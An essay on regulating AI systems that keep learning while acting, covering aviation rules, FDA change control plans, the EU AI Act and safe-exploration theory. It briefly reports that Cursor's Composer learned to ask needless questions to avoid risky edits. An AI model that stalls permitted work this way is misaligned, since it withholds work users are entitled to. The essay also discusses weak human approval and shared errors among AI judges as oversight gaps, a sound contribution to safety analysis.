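The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in operation, from "learning" AI, which does. The designer of a learned system may use flight data to train an updated version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, the work of showing that its risks are acceptable. Nobody can put every version of a learning system through this process, so the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The FAA regards learning systems as a subject for continuing research. It warns that they may adapt in ways that make them perform worse, and that they may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring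 or repeated certification.

Freezing a system before it acts fits aviation, where the designer takes responsibility for the design. It also fits the FAA's view that pilots need a solid understanding of how their automation works and fails. That understanding would be harder to maintain if the automation changed between flights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The guidelines cover offline learning, in which the model is "frozen" when the agency approves it, "but not online learning processes", in which the model keeps learning in operation. They do not expressly prohibit online learning, but a manufacturer seeking approval for such a system would have no agreed method of showing that it was safe.

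The draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 has a similar scope. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies writing it, says the draft allows only supervised offline learning, in which a model trains in advance on examples with known answers. It says this "limits risk by preventing online learning", and it describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that changes every day could move from one category to the other without anyone knowing. The two bodies hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the working group responsible, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

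*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a paper from Airbus Defence and Space by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, illustrates how engineers would work under this standard. Its hypothetical example is a network that locates the receiving aircraft in camera images during refuelling in the air. The network has to recognise two types of fighter, the F-15 and the F-16, above sea or desert and in clear or cloudy skies. Four lighting conditions, from a cloudy morning to a sunny afternoon, must each supply a quarter of the images for training and for most of the tests. Engineers train and verify the model, build it into the aircraft's hardware and software, and verify it again. Freezing the model allows them to list the conditions it will meet and test it in all of them. If the air force bought a third type of fighter, they would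 have to train and check a new version.

### Principle or immature methods?

Aviation may exclude online learning only because nobody yet knows how to assure it. The history of the European guidance supports this reading. Issue 02 also left out reinforcement learning, but in June EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 that includes it. The new draft also covers symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge, and advanced automation, where the human user may be absent during operation.

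Engineers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval, so EASA's addition of reinforcement learning does not mean that aircraft may learn in flight. The agency's announcement does not mention online learning among the additions. The change shows that EASA excludes techniques for which it lacks guidance and reconsiders them later. EUROCAE is moving in the same direction and has a study due in June 2027 on what its standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

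Aviation regulators restrict even frozen models. Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept no machine learning at the two highest levels of criticality, where a failure of the aircraft function would have catastrophic or hazardous effects. The limit is lower still for unsupervised learning, where the training examples come without answers. The draft of ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover the top two levels either. Aviation therefore offers less support for the freeze-first position than it first seems to. Current practice is to require a frozen model and also to keep it out of the functions where a failure is most likely to kill people. A rule that allowed any frozen and tested system to take irreversible actions would be more permissive.

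A regulator who can't tell whether a learning system is safe should keep it away from irreversible actions today, whether the obstacle is permanent or the methods are just immature. Unlike a prohibition on principle, a refusal based on immature methods should end when engineers can show that a learning process keeps a system within safe limits. Chan suggests that researchers might avoid the problems altogether by solving continual learning in a way that lets a system keep its core values while updating everything else, but nobody has yet shown how to do this.

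Freezing may also suit aviation unusually well. The FAA expects the developer of a learned system to consider, before approval, the full range of conditions the system will meet during its life. This is feasible for a camera that looks for two types of fighter. But an office's customers, staff and legal duties change constantly, so an agent that stopped learning on its first day there would fall further behind each month. Even in aviation, conditions can change after a model is frozen. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) noted that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context as well as to model updates, and suggested that authorities ask how operators will detect data drift after deployment. Medical regulators, who face similar changes, have begun to approve some modifications in advance.

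### Weapons that change their own rules

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these weapons partly by their ability to change their own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. The committee was prepared to accept, under conditions, weapons with some autonomous functions that stay within limits set by commanders.

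This line is narrower than a ban on learning. It might permit a missile to become better at recognising vehicles while its rules for engaging them stayed the same. But a change in what the missile recognises as a military vehicle also changes what it will hit, so someone who favours freezing would want to freeze the recognition system as well as the rules of engagement.

Civil aviation standards may indirectly bring about part of this. European law leaves the airworthiness of military aircraft to national regulators rather than EASA, but de Cacqueray and colleagues note that military aviation commonly adapts civil standards. They consider the draft process for automatic target recognition as well as for refuelling. If defence ministries adopted that process with its present scope, a target recogniser would have to stop learning before it entered service. Its engineers could then test how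 often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and the result would still apply when the weapon was in use. An acceptable error rate in tests would not settle whether the weapon should be allowed to fire without a person's approval.

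## The case for letting systems keep learning within approved limits

Freezing a system keeps it as its developers tested it, but the conditions it works in keep changing. When a hospital replaces its laboratory software, nurses start recording vital signs at a different time, or a new disease arrives, an unchanged model can begin to give worse answers. Supporters of learning within approved limits want a regulator to approve in advance how a system may change and how its maker must check each change. The system could then adapt to new conditions without changing in ways nobody has assessed.

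### What happens to frozen models

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed their tests before release, and nobody changed their models, alarm thresholds or purposes during the study.

The study measured AUROC, which describes how well a model ranks patients by risk, and calibration slope, which compares the predicted risks with what happened. AUROC is the chance that a patient who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The calibration slope should be close to 1. A lower value means that the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low.

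| Task | AUROC in tests | AUROC after month six | Slope in tests | Slope after month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Supporting diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Predicting outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The models still ranked patients fairly well, but within months the sizes of their predicted risks started to become unreliable. That matters wherever staff act on a threshold. If a ward calls the emergency team at a predicted risk of 30 per cent, a badly calibrated model will lead it to call the team for too many or too few patients, even if the model ranks them correctly.

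The decline was much more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. For instance, laboratory results were more often still pending when the model made its prediction. A model that kept learning might adapt to the gaps, but the hospital might do better to fix its data supply. Kopanitsa also excluded retrained systems, so the study can't show whether retraining would have helped.

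*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen and retrained models. The models used records from a hospital in Western Australia to predict how many patients arriving at the emergency department would need a bed. The frozen model learned from 133,814 visits in 2016 and 2017, then made predictions for 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its forecast was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, compared with 4.0 for a model retrained every six months and 4.5 for one retrained every three months. The gap widened over time, and the worst quarter was early 2022, when the state had its first major wave of COVID-19.

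The frozen model's average AUROC was a little higher in those six years than in its original tests, so a hospital that checked only its ranking would have seen no problem. However, the study is better evidence against freezing a model permanently than against freezing it before it acts. Retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six, to within the margin of error, and six months is plenty of time to test a frozen version. Neither retraining schedule stopped the bed error from growing over the years.

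Some models last much longer. According to *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on 2008 admissions to Hong Kong's intensive care units still had an AUROC of 0.85 when predicting deaths in 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on 2017 admissions. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which covers Polish intensive care units from 2010 to 2020, describes a model that came to predict too many deaths but still ranked patients well. Re-estimating its baseline risk would correct that, and staff can check one new number far more easily than a retrained network.

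Steep declines can also be misleading. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that its model fell from 0.881 to 0.777 on one measure of accuracy over a year. But that measure depends on how common denials are, and they had become rarer. The model's AUROC fell by only 0.035. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.586 on later patients, but there were only 60 of them. Frozen models clearly do get worse, but the decline varies so much between tasks that a rule based on one typical rate of decay would be wrong for most of them.

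### Agents that learn on the job

Language models have learned mainly from what people have written. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions keeps producing new data, and that data gets better as the agent improves.

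They expect such agents to learn over months or years rather than within one conversation, and to take their rewards from measured results rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, could track someone's sleep and activity through wearable devices and adjust its advice according to what had worked for that person, which it could not have learned in training before release.

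AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, is one of their main examples, but it is weaker support for learning in use. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. A failed proof harms nobody, and AlphaProof could make as many attempts as its developers could pay for, whereas the health assistant has one patient, who may not recover from bad advice.

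Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. But they also think learning can make agents safer. Unlike a fixed system, a learning agent can adjust when equipment fails or a pandemic changes how people live, and it could detect that people are unhappy with its behaviour and correct its goals by trial and error. That is a good reason to let a system learn where its errors are recoverable, but if the error is a fatal dose, the correction can only help later patients.

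The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made an everyday version of the argument in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. After many hours of trying to get language models to help with the podcast, Patel found them reasonably good at the tasks but unable to improve with feedback as a human assistant would. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

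Written instructions help agents more than this comparison suggests, as Tablan and colleagues showed with their bank agent. Cursor has also had modest gains from updating weights on live work. But Patel is right that an employee who never improved would be much less useful. His argument leaves open which duties the agent needs while it is improving. The office agent can learn nearly everything about a firm's records by sorting them, and it would learn little more by permanently deleting them itself.

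### Surgeons and apprentices

People take irreversible actions while they are still learning. A trainee surgeon cuts into living patients, and an apprentice electrician installs wiring that could burn down a house. Nobody would want surgeons to stop learning once they qualified, and a hospital that allowed only fully trained surgeons to operate would eventually run out of them. It can seem inconsistent to forbid AI systems from acting while they learn when we allow people to do so.

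Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate on patients only under conditions. Trainees must first pass examinations and obtain a licence to practise medicine. They then take on duties in stages, perhaps closing wounds before they perform a whole operation, and move up once senior surgeons have seen enough of their work. During the difficult parts, a supervisor stands at the table and can take over within seconds. If a qualified surgeon later becomes dangerous, the authorities can withdraw the licence. Some early patients still do worse than they would have with an experienced surgeon, and the profession accepts this because there is no other way to produce experienced surgeons.

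Graded duties would suit AI systems well. The office agent could begin by suggesting folders, then move files, and later propose deletions for someone to approve. Supervision is harder to copy because a senior surgeon watches one operation at a time, while an agent can process thousands of records in an hour. Somebody who clicks "approve" on all of them isn't usefully supervising the agent.

Licensing is harder still, because it relies on the assumption that a surgeon will be much the same next month. Long experience supports that assumption for human surgeons, who don't forget where the arteries are when they learn a new stitch. But a neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one.

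An AI system can also spread a bad lesson much further than a surgeon can, because a single update can teach it to every copy at once. Suppose a trainee surgeon picks up a habit that seriously harms one patient in 200, and performs 200 operations before anyone notices. On average, one patient would be harmed. If 5,000 copies of a program picked up the same habit in one update and each performed 200 operations, the average would be 5,000 patients.

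Copying also has advantages. A lesson from one injury could protect the patients of every other copy, while each generation of surgeons has to relearn some things. Developers can also test a new version on thousands of old cases before it treats a patient, which no examiner can do with a person. The comparison with surgeons therefore supports letting machines learn in stages, with much more testing between stages than surgeons get.

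### The FDA's approved change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a system of this kind for medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change has to apply again. Since the law changed in December 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve changes in advance by approving a plan for them, which it calls a "predetermined change control plan".

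The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 reissue keeps them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with an approved plan can install the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The guidance isn't binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an approved plan, the device would generally be considered adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA could seek to have it seized.

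The first part of the plan describes the changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. They might improve accuracy by retraining on new data, allow the device to work with another make of scanner, or adapt it to patients for whom there was too little data before. The plan should say how often updates are expected and whether every copy will change in the same way or, for example, each hospital's copy will adapt to that hospital. The device must keep its original intended use.

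The second part sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and install each update. The model's developers must have no access to the test data, and the manufacturer must set the pass mark beforehand. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The tests compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original catches small losses that add up. If updates were compared only with the previous version and each could be two points worse, five updates could all pass and leave the model ten points worse.

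The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the tests control those risks, and considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. Two changes may each be harmless alone but cause problems together, for instance if one makes a monitor less sensitive and the other extends its use to sicker patients.

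### Devices that update themselves

The FDA's guidance expressly covers "continuous learning", in which software installs updates without a person's involvement, and allows for devices that adapt continuously as they receive new data. The agency says only that it "will consider" such plans. It notes that they add complexity, suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go, and advises them to discuss the idea with reviewers first. Current civil aviation guidelines are stricter and cover only models that have stopped learning.

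Even so, a device that updates itself would have to follow the second part of its plan. Each change would still need test data kept apart from training, a pass mark and a way to reject failures. In practice, the device would go through a fast, automatic cycle of training, testing and release, much like Cursor's, and its weights wouldn't change freely between patients. The main difference from the freeze-first position is that the regulator would approve the procedure once instead of examining each version.

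The procedure then has to be good enough to replace that examination, and the FDA lets the manufacturer set most of the numbers. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built software to make these decisions automatically and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis. The original model caught 72.3 per cent of cases. A later version caught 70.2 per cent, which was above the fixed minimum of 66 per cent but further below the original than the rules allowed, so the software sent it to clinicians for review. The researchers had created this fault themselves, and their thresholds were illustrative.

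In tests with batches of 500 patients, AEGIS also detected every time that patients were coming from a different hospital, and it raised no false alarms. But it looks only for changes in the model's inputs. If the same symptoms came to indicate a different disease, the inputs might look normal while the predictions went wrong.

A self-updating device may also forget what it learned earlier. *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA (2026), proposes separate measures of how much an update improves results on current patients, how much earlier knowledge it preserves, and how far a score has moved simply because the test data changed. In the paper's simulations, models could both learn and remember when the patient population changed gradually, but had to give up some of one for the other when it changed quickly. A frozen model is most likely to fail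 when the change is sudden, so the case for learning and the risk of learning badly may both be greatest then.

Learning also depends on finding out what happened to the patient. At the hospitals Kopanitsa studied, confirming sepsis took 3 to 14 days, and confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took 2 to 8 weeks. A system that updated itself every hour would mostly be learning from data other than these confirmed outcomes.

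### A monitor in intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads an intensive-care patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The software raises too many false alarms. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining on more data, provided that false alarms fall significantly and the share of real emergencies detected stays within a set margin of the original.

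The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original monitor detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer has to show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the new version detects at least 88 per cent. If the new version detects 90 per cent of 500 test emergencies, its true rate could still be slightly below 88 per cent, and the update fails. If it detects 90 per cent of 1,000, the lower confidence limit is about 88.4 per cent, and the update passes. The plan therefore limits how fast the monitor can change, because a hospital needs time to see another 1,000 emergencies, and reusing the old ones would gradually fit the model to those cases.

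When the regulator approves the margin, it accepts that the new version might miss up to two more emergencies in every hundred in return for fewer false alarms. That could well be worthwhile, since nurses who hear constant false alarms may stop responding to real ones. But a patient whose emergency goes undetected may die, so approving the margin is a decision about irreversible harm, even though the software only sounds an alarm.

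In the FDA's second version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, but it must submit a new application because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. The new ability may be the most valuable thing the model has learned, but the plan doesn't cover it because nobody expected it.

### Plans in use

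Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring from CT scans, has had an update of this kind. The diagnosis can otherwise require a surgical biopsy, which is sometimes fatal. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the approved version with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. On the same 300 patients, the second version detected 44.6 per cent of cases, up from 41.0 per cent, and correctly ruled out 88.0 per cent of the other patients, up from 86.6 per cent. These differences could be due to chance.

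Under the plan, the new version had to meet the same minimum standards as the original, detecting more than 30 per cent of cases and correctly ruling out more than 80 per cent of other patients. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first version on either measure, a generous margin for a program that had detected 41 per cent of cases. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve. More important here, the new version didn't learn from use. Its developers trained it on the same group of patients as the first version, then tested it as a fixed model. The plan saved the company an application, but the result would also satisfy someone who wanted every system frozen before it acted.

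Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that researchers found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168, or 16.7 per cent, so the exact figure is uncertain. The plans are also new, while *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026.

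A device with a plan doesn't necessarily adapt by itself. Afdideh and colleagues describe marketed AI devices as "generally locked" after authorisation, and say any later change goes through controlled checks. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but there is no well-known example of an authorised device that retrains itself on data from its own patients and installs the result. After several years, the plans have shown that a regulator can approve changes in advance, but they have produced very little evidence about devices that learn while in use.

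We can also learn little from them about systems that act alone. Of the FDA's six hypothetical devices, five sound an alarm, mark an image or give advice, and leave the next step to a clinician. Even the software that works out ventilator settings only recommends them, and a healthcare provider enters them into the machine. The sixth device does act by itself, but it only adjusts how an ultrasound scanner takes its pictures.

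### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment for such a change. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documents do not count as substantial.

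A European provider could therefore legally put a learning system on the market and let it change within limits the provider had written down. Article 15(4) also requires developers of learning systems specifically to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will become inputs for later learning, and to have measures to deal with such feedback loops. The office agent would have this problem if it learned its next rule from records it had misfiled.

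The Act is much less detailed than the FDA's guidance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe a planned change. A provider might claim to meet the requirement with either a fifty-page protocol with pass marks or the sentence "The model will improve as it gathers data." Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the FDA's plans. Medical devices in Europe must also satisfy separate device regulations, which have their own procedures for changes.

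None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

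The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for, not by whether their actions can be undone. An agent that tidies an ordinary firm's customer records would probably not count as high-risk, so it could keep learning and deleting records without any of the three provisions applying to it.

### Changes nobody foresaw

A plan can list only the changes somebody has thought of. That limit is manageable for the intensive-care monitor, which reads a few signals and either sounds an alarm or doesn't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes most authorised AI devices as narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still assess. The office agent reads whatever the staff write and can do anything its permissions allow. Its developers could plan for it to learn where disputed accounts go, but they couldn't list every conclusion it might draw from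 six months of corrections.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats change plans as the central mechanism for regulating medical agents that keep improving themselves. That is a difficult role for plans that depend on a short list of specific changes. The FDA considers most changes to a device's stated uses too difficult to assess in advance, and a general agent can acquire a new use within hours.

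A plan for a general agent could instead limit the results of learning. The agent could learn anything, but each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests before it replaced the old one. The test designers would not need to predict what the agent will learn, but they would still need to predict how it could fail, because the tests find only the problems they thought to look for. Cursor, for example, did not anticipate that Composer would start asking needless questions to avoid risky edits.

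Tests of general agents are also harder to grade than tests of monitors. A monitor either detected the emergency or missed it, but a general agent produces letters, plans and long series of actions, and developers increasingly use another language model to judge them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating such a judge. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices doesn't settle what evidence is needed for a change selected by an AI judge. Some early evidence suggests that judges from different model families make the same errors. If so, adding a second judge would help less than one might hope.

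Developers can list what an agent may do much more easily than everything it might learn. A plan for the office agent could let it revise its filing rules every day, but require each revision to be tested on old records whose correct place staff had confirmed, and any new permission to go through a fresh review. The agent would not be permitted to delete records permanently. It could still learn to recognise duplicates and expired records and queue them for deletion by a member of staff or a separately tested frozen version of the agent.

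## The case for learners that hold back when unsure

The change plan for the office agent would leave every permanent deletion to somebody else. A bolder proposal is to let the agent delete records itself while it keeps learning, as long as it stops and asks whenever it is unsure, much as a clerk does in the first month of a job. The advantage is that the agent would be cautious only where it is ignorant. It could handle its ten-thousandth closed account alone but take its first court order to a member of staff.

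Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can learn safely even when some mistakes are irreversible. But the agent generally needs help, and an ordinary office may not meet those assumptions.

### Why ordinary guarantees fail

Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much worse it does in total than a chosen standard, such as the best fixed policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation). A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps it takes. If the office agent makes 100 filing errors in its first 1,000 records and 1,000 in its first 100,000, its error rate has fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The timing of the errors makes no difference, because later good work can outweigh any of them.

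A learner judged in this way can try everything and see what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees do essentially that. Their designers have to assume that every mistake is recoverable. They may reset the learner to its starting point after each attempt, limit the loss from any single action, or assume that the world is ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) defines a process that moves between states as ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and never gets trapped in a cycle. In an ergodic environment, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) put it in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. A helicopter's environment is not ergodic, for example, because a helicopter that crashes cannot return to its earlier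 state. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice.

If each step carries a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a below 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it would have to cut the risk to about one in 100,000 per step.

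Even steady improvement may not be enough to prevent an irreparable mistake. Suppose an agent's risk of making one at step t is 1/(1,000 + t), which starts at about 0.1 per cent and falls towards zero. Multiplying its chances of avoiding one at each step gives a probability of 1,000/(1,000 + n) of surviving n steps. That is a half after 1,000 steps and a tenth after 9,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The agent is an excellent learner by the ordinary measure, because its average risk per step tends to zero. But total risk matters more when mistakes are irreparable, and the agent's total risk keeps growing.

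There are problems that no learner can reliably solve on its own. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe one, called "Heaven or Hell", in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one, and after that it cannot switch. Any guarantee of safe learning therefore needs some extra source of information.

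### Keeping a way back

Engineers first tried to make exploration safe by keeping the learner in situations it could return from. Moldovan and Abbeel compared this to a novice flying a model helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to switch it off safely. Their method lets an agent explore only under policies that would let it return whenever it was recalled, with a probability that the user sets.

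An agent may be unable to return safely even when a way back exists. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent has two equally likely maps, and the way home runs through a different place on each. A route exists whichever map is right, but the agent has no safe plan for returning because it doesn't know which one that is. Moldovan and Abbeel also proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it rules out some safe policies. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, their method explored better than the standard ones, which got stuck.

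Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had a simulated robot learn to undo its work while it learned the task. One policy attempts the task, and another, the reset policy, returns everything to the start. Before each action, the program estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate is too low, the robot doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. As the robot gets better at undoing things, it can explore further.

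This method halved the number of manual resets in a task where a robot pushes a puck that can slide out of reach, and cut them roughly tenfold in a task where a running figure can fall off a cliff. Those are large improvements, but each remaining reset is a mistake that the learner could not undo and a person had to repair. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that an imperfect reset policy can miss dangerous states early in training. A person can reset a simulation after such a mistake, but cannot reset a patient who has been harmed.

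Taking only reversible actions also avoids the harder question of when an irreversible action is right. An office agent that took only actions it could undo would never permanently delete anything. That may be a good rule, but it doesn't help an agent decide which records it should delete.

### Agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved how dangerous exploration becomes when there is no guaranteed way back. They considered "asymptotically optimal" agents, meaning agents that eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. An agent that has driven off a cliff can meet this lenient standard, since every policy may do equally well at the bottom.

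Cohen and colleagues showed that even asymptotic optimality is too much to ask of an agent that has to survive. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event will happen or the agent will permanently lose any real opportunity to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up in a state where it could not destroy itself if it tried. They call this second state incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself.

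The proof depends on the agent never being able to stop experimenting. Suppose it has pressed a button nine times with poor results and decides never to press it again. In one possible world that fits everything it has seen, a tenth press would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every possible world therefore has to press again. The same is true after the hundredth press, and for every other sequence of actions. If a sequence remains available and has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

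The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the real world yields nearly maximal rewards forever. If people did give the agent such rewards, and it could recognise this, it could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues remark that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents are destroyed or incapacitated even without the assumption.

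These conclusions are about an unlimited future, and they don't specify when the disaster would happen. Few engineers try to build an agent that is optimal in every possible world. A practical agent can rule out many worlds from the start, much as one of the researchers did as a child when he wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, thought it unlikely, and never tried. But the theorem does mean that nobody can guarantee both that an agent will find the best behaviour whatever the world is like and that it will survive the search in a dangerous one.

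An agent can stop exploring when further experiments are no longer worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing at present, but may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. At first the agent gains by testing the uncertain action. If a test at step 100 still fails, the probability that the action will never give a reward has risen to 102/103, and the agent does better by taking the certain 1/2 from then on. It will miss the larger reward if it ever becomes available. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

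### Letting somebody else explore

An agent can also leave exploration to a person who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee, which normally takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. When it stands to learn a lot, it lets a mentor choose the action and watches what happens. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

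In tests, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid scattered with rewards and with traps that, once entered, gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor or the three agents that explored for themselves and fell into the traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. A mentor can therefore be useful without being good at the task, as long as it avoids traps. But Mentee is safe only while exploring. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still walk into a trap if it has drawn the wrong lesson from what it saw.

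Plaut, Zhu and Russell set out to bound the whole risk, including the risk from the agent's own decisions. In each of n rounds, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. The payoff in round i is the probability pᵢ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent wants to make the product of the payoffs as large as possible, because that product is its chance of getting through all n rounds. If mᵢ is the payoff the mentor's action would have earned in round i, the agent's regret is

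(m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ) − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

If the mentor had a 99 per cent chance of getting through safely and the agent had 95 per cent, the regret would be 0.04. For the agent to be nearly as safe as the mentor, the total regret, not just the average per round, has to tend to zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent also never sees the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn whether the chance of a crash was one in a million or one in ten. It can learn only from the mentor's answers.

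The learner must be able to apply those answers to similar cases to learn anything from them. Plaut and colleagues call this "local generalization". If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, then taking it in a situation at distance x can be worse than what the mentor would do there by at most a constant times x. For example, two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres but are otherwise alike would usually need the same treatment.

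### Ask constantly or almost surely fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, if an agent asks for help in only a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1, the maximum. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

Their proof places situations along a line and divides it into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds. With the constant in local generalization set to 1, each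 wrong action carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but over 450,000 rounds the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about one in 77,000.

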